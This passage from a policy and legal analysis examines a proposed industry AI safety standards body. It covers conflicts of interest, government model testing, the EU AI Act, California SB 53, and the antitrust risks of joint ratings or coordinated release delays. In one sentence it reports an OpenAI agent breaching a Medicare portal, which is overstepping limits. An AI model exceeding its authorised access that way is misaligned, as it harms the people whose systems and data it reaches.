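The companies founding the body would also be the ones it was supposed to restrain. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise timetable for making the scheme mandatory. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Gartner analyst Nader Henein rejects self-regulation outright because of the conflicts of interest.

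Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the standards could be so strict that only the founders could meet them. Suppose an assessment costs $10 million. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each assessment, and one with $100 million would spend 10%. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

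Open-weight developers have more at stake in the choice of rules. A company that sells access to a model can fix a problem after release by adding a filter, but a company that publishes the weights can't do that for copies people have already downloaded. A body that rated models together with their safeguards would therefore tend to rate open-weight models as more dangerous. That may be right, but it will look self-serving if companies that sell closed models decide it without open-weight developers.

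Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although SAFA could cover them later if their models passed its benchmarks. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta released an unrated model as capable as the rated ones, an attacker could use it instead.

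SAFA's membership would matter less if it controlled its own funding and made its own judgements. Its founders could pay a fixed levy into a central fund and let SAFA assign evaluators at random, as the Gujarat trial did for pollution auditors. They could also keep their own employees off any panel that rates a competitor. No published plan includes these protections.

### Bodies that write guidance

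The three founders already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund the Forum, which doesn't rate models but publishes guidance that members can ignore without penalty. Meta's membership suggests that a company can accept shared guidance while refusing a shared decision-maker.

Other groups could supply the test procedure for a joint rating. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to join a committee that will write a framework by consensus. ANSI accredits standards committees in the US. Another project, Appia, will write open specifications that third parties can use to check whether a model meets a standard, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Both projects aim to cover more than capability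 thresholds.

The White House accord of September 29 requires even less agreement. Meta signed it, which is compatible with Zuckerberg's position because each company keeps control of its own checks. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

On December 3 the signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will choose its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The result will be six separate opinions about six companies' controls, and nobody has promised to make them comparable.

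### Testing by the US government

The June 2026 order called for voluntary early access. The US has also had a classified benchmarking process since that month, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The government therefore has its own evidence.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government can still keep a developer that displeases it from selling its models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

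This route has the power that SAFA would lack, but outsiders can't see how the government uses it. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials would not release details of the framework as of early November. If neither the test nor the threshold is public, a developer can't predict its rating, and the public can't tell whether that rating reflects a danger to security or a political dispute.

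OpenAI's June blueprint asks Congress to strengthen CAISI and write several states' AI laws into federal law, which would then override state law, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### The European and Californian laws

The European Union's AI Act already sets out a legal procedure for classifying general-purpose models. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission makes the decision.

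The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute line. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it if they suspect that a model qualifies or poses a concrete risk in Europe. The Commission can then demand documents, require access to the source code, and test the model or appoint experts to test it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it.

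This arrangement separates the people who raise the alarm from the people who decide, and it doesn't require the developer's consent. But the classification has only one level, defined by how a model compares with its competitors rather than by a particular danger. A designation would not show whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The Commission would need a more specific threshold before its decision could replace the ratings in developers' frameworks.

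California's SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds but defines the catastrophic risks that its framework must address. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

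A company with a lax threshold can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict threshold. But the law could give a voluntary joint rating some force. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, wrote in its framework that it would accept a neutral panel's rating, California could fine it for ignoring that rating. Alder could remove the commitment by amending the framework, but it would have to publish and explain the change.

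International efforts are less developed. On September 22, the EU and 21 countries called for international oversight of frontier AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing countries, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Australia was planning tighter controls by November, after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. CEPA calls the combined result so far a "cacophony". A developer could receive several official classifications of the same model, based on different tests.

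### Which parts of a joint rating are legally risky?

US antitrust law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose Alder and Birch agree that a certain simulated cyberattack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, is the right test for cyber ability. Their customers can now compare the two models, and neither company has promised to sell less or charge more. A court would usually judge that agreement by its effects and would probably find few harmful ones. An agreement that neither company would release a model rated "above" before March looks much more like a cartel, because customers would lose two products and the competition between them.

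The table shows how US courts would probably treat different steps:

| Step | Likely treatment | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a test | Judged by its effects | Designing the test so that a rival fails |
| Sharing results | Judged by its effects | Revealing prices, launch dates or product plans |
| Publishing a joint rating | Judged by its effects | Letting a competitor control the decision |
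| Agreeing to delay or withhold models | Possibly illegal without proof of its effects | Setting a common date or limiting how much each company sells |
| Refusing to deal with an unrated developer | Possibly an illegal boycott | Controlling computing power that the developer needs |

A developer can avoid most of the risk in the fourth row by deciding alone. OpenAI cancelled a release at the end of September over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary. A company may make that decision for its own reasons without breaking the law on agreements. A joint panel could likewise publish a rating and let each developer decide alone how to respond.

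Developers could not count on safety as a defence for a joint delay. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss prices until a customer had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would have a better argument if a short delay let them build something customers wanted, such as protection against theft, but they would have to show that they needed the delay to build it.

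The boycott problem arises when companies attach consequences to a rating. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association tested gas burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for burners without it. One manufacturer complained that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, and treated the alleged refusal as conduct that could be illegal without proof of wider harm to the market.

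Later decisions made courts more willing to examine a boycott's effects before ruling on it. But courts remain suspicious when the companies involved control something their competitor needs. For AI, that could be computing power. If SAFA's members agreed to deny cloud services to any developer without a rating, Google, as a cloud provider, would be cutting off a company it competes with.

### How companies have abused standards

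In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a competitor used a standards body's authority against a new product. Hydrolevel's device cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low and, unlike the market leader's version, had a time delay. An executive of the market leader was vice-chair of the society's subcommittee on the relevant safety code. He and the subcommittee's chair helped draft a question to the society about devices with a delay, and the chair then prepared the answer. The reply went out on the society's letterhead and implied that such devices were unsafe. The market leader's sales staff then used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

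The Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had appeared to speak for it, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. A rating body would run the same risk if it asked an Alder employee to interpret "significantly help" for Birch's model. Even if the body had set the threshold honestly, it could be liable for how a volunteer used it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a fire-safety association's vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The producers had followed the association's rules, and many state and local governments routinely adopted the code as law. The producers therefore argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which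 antitrust law protects.

The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had financial interests in the result. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law that requires everyone to delay dangerous models, but they don't have the same protection from competition law when they pack a private committee that writes the rule. The case gives a body such as SAFA a reason to limit how many votes any industry can control and to record the technical grounds for each decision.

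### What protection do standards bodies have?

A 2004 US law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, gives qualifying standards bodies partial protection in antitrust cases. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If a body has notified the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from that body, instead of the usual triple damages.

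The protection covers checking whether products conform to a standard, as well as writing the standard, so it might cover some ratings. But the body must be open, balance different interests, offer appeals and decide by consensus. The committee ANSI is advertising would fit these requirements better than an authority whose membership three developers control. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

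Government supervision, which FINRA has, can provide stronger protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to an outside dealer without giving him a hearing. No agency could review that decision, and the Supreme Court found the exchange liable. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange fix commission rates because the SEC had authority over them and actively reviewed them. SAFA would have weaker protection because no agency supervises it. Direct regulation avoids most of the problem, because if a government orders Alder and Birch to wait, they have not made an agreement with each other.

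### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On September 12, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

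Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the subscribers have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Similar statements are not enough, because competitors often act alike for their own reasons. The four companies' leaders publicly endorsed a direction but did not announce a common date or limit, which helps their defence, although private messages could show that they had gone further. OpenAI later proposed a perplexity limit that no developer would cross, and this would look more like an agreement if its competitors accepted it.

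Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. They can both be right if Altman means shared tests and Amodei also means decisions about pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate. He thought this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out.

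In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could specify which test results developers may share and when a neutral party should hold them. But even if the Justice Department wrote that it didn't intend to challenge a plan, private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue.

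Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the White House's AI task force and attended its December meeting with the six signatories, but his presence does not make their agreements lawful. The Defense Production Act offers a more formal route. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that follow the agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no approach less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

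### European competition law

The EU similarly distinguishes between sharing a standard and limiting competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on standards normally raises no competition concerns if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. A voluntary test for AI models could meet these conditions, but a binding common minimum would need closer review because the parties would have to follow it.

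In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though all three had the technology to do better. A common minimum standard for AI developers avoids this problem as long as they don't agree to stop there.

European law also leaves more room for a joint decision to withhold products. In 1999, the Commission approved an agreement between washing-machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It accepted that this reduced consumers' choice, but found that lower electricity bills and less pollution outweighed the loss. AI developers could make a similar argument for delaying a dangerous model. They would have to show that customers received a fair share of the benefit and that a less restrictive agreement would not work. They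 would also have much less evidence about the size of the benefit than the manufacturers had about electricity savings.
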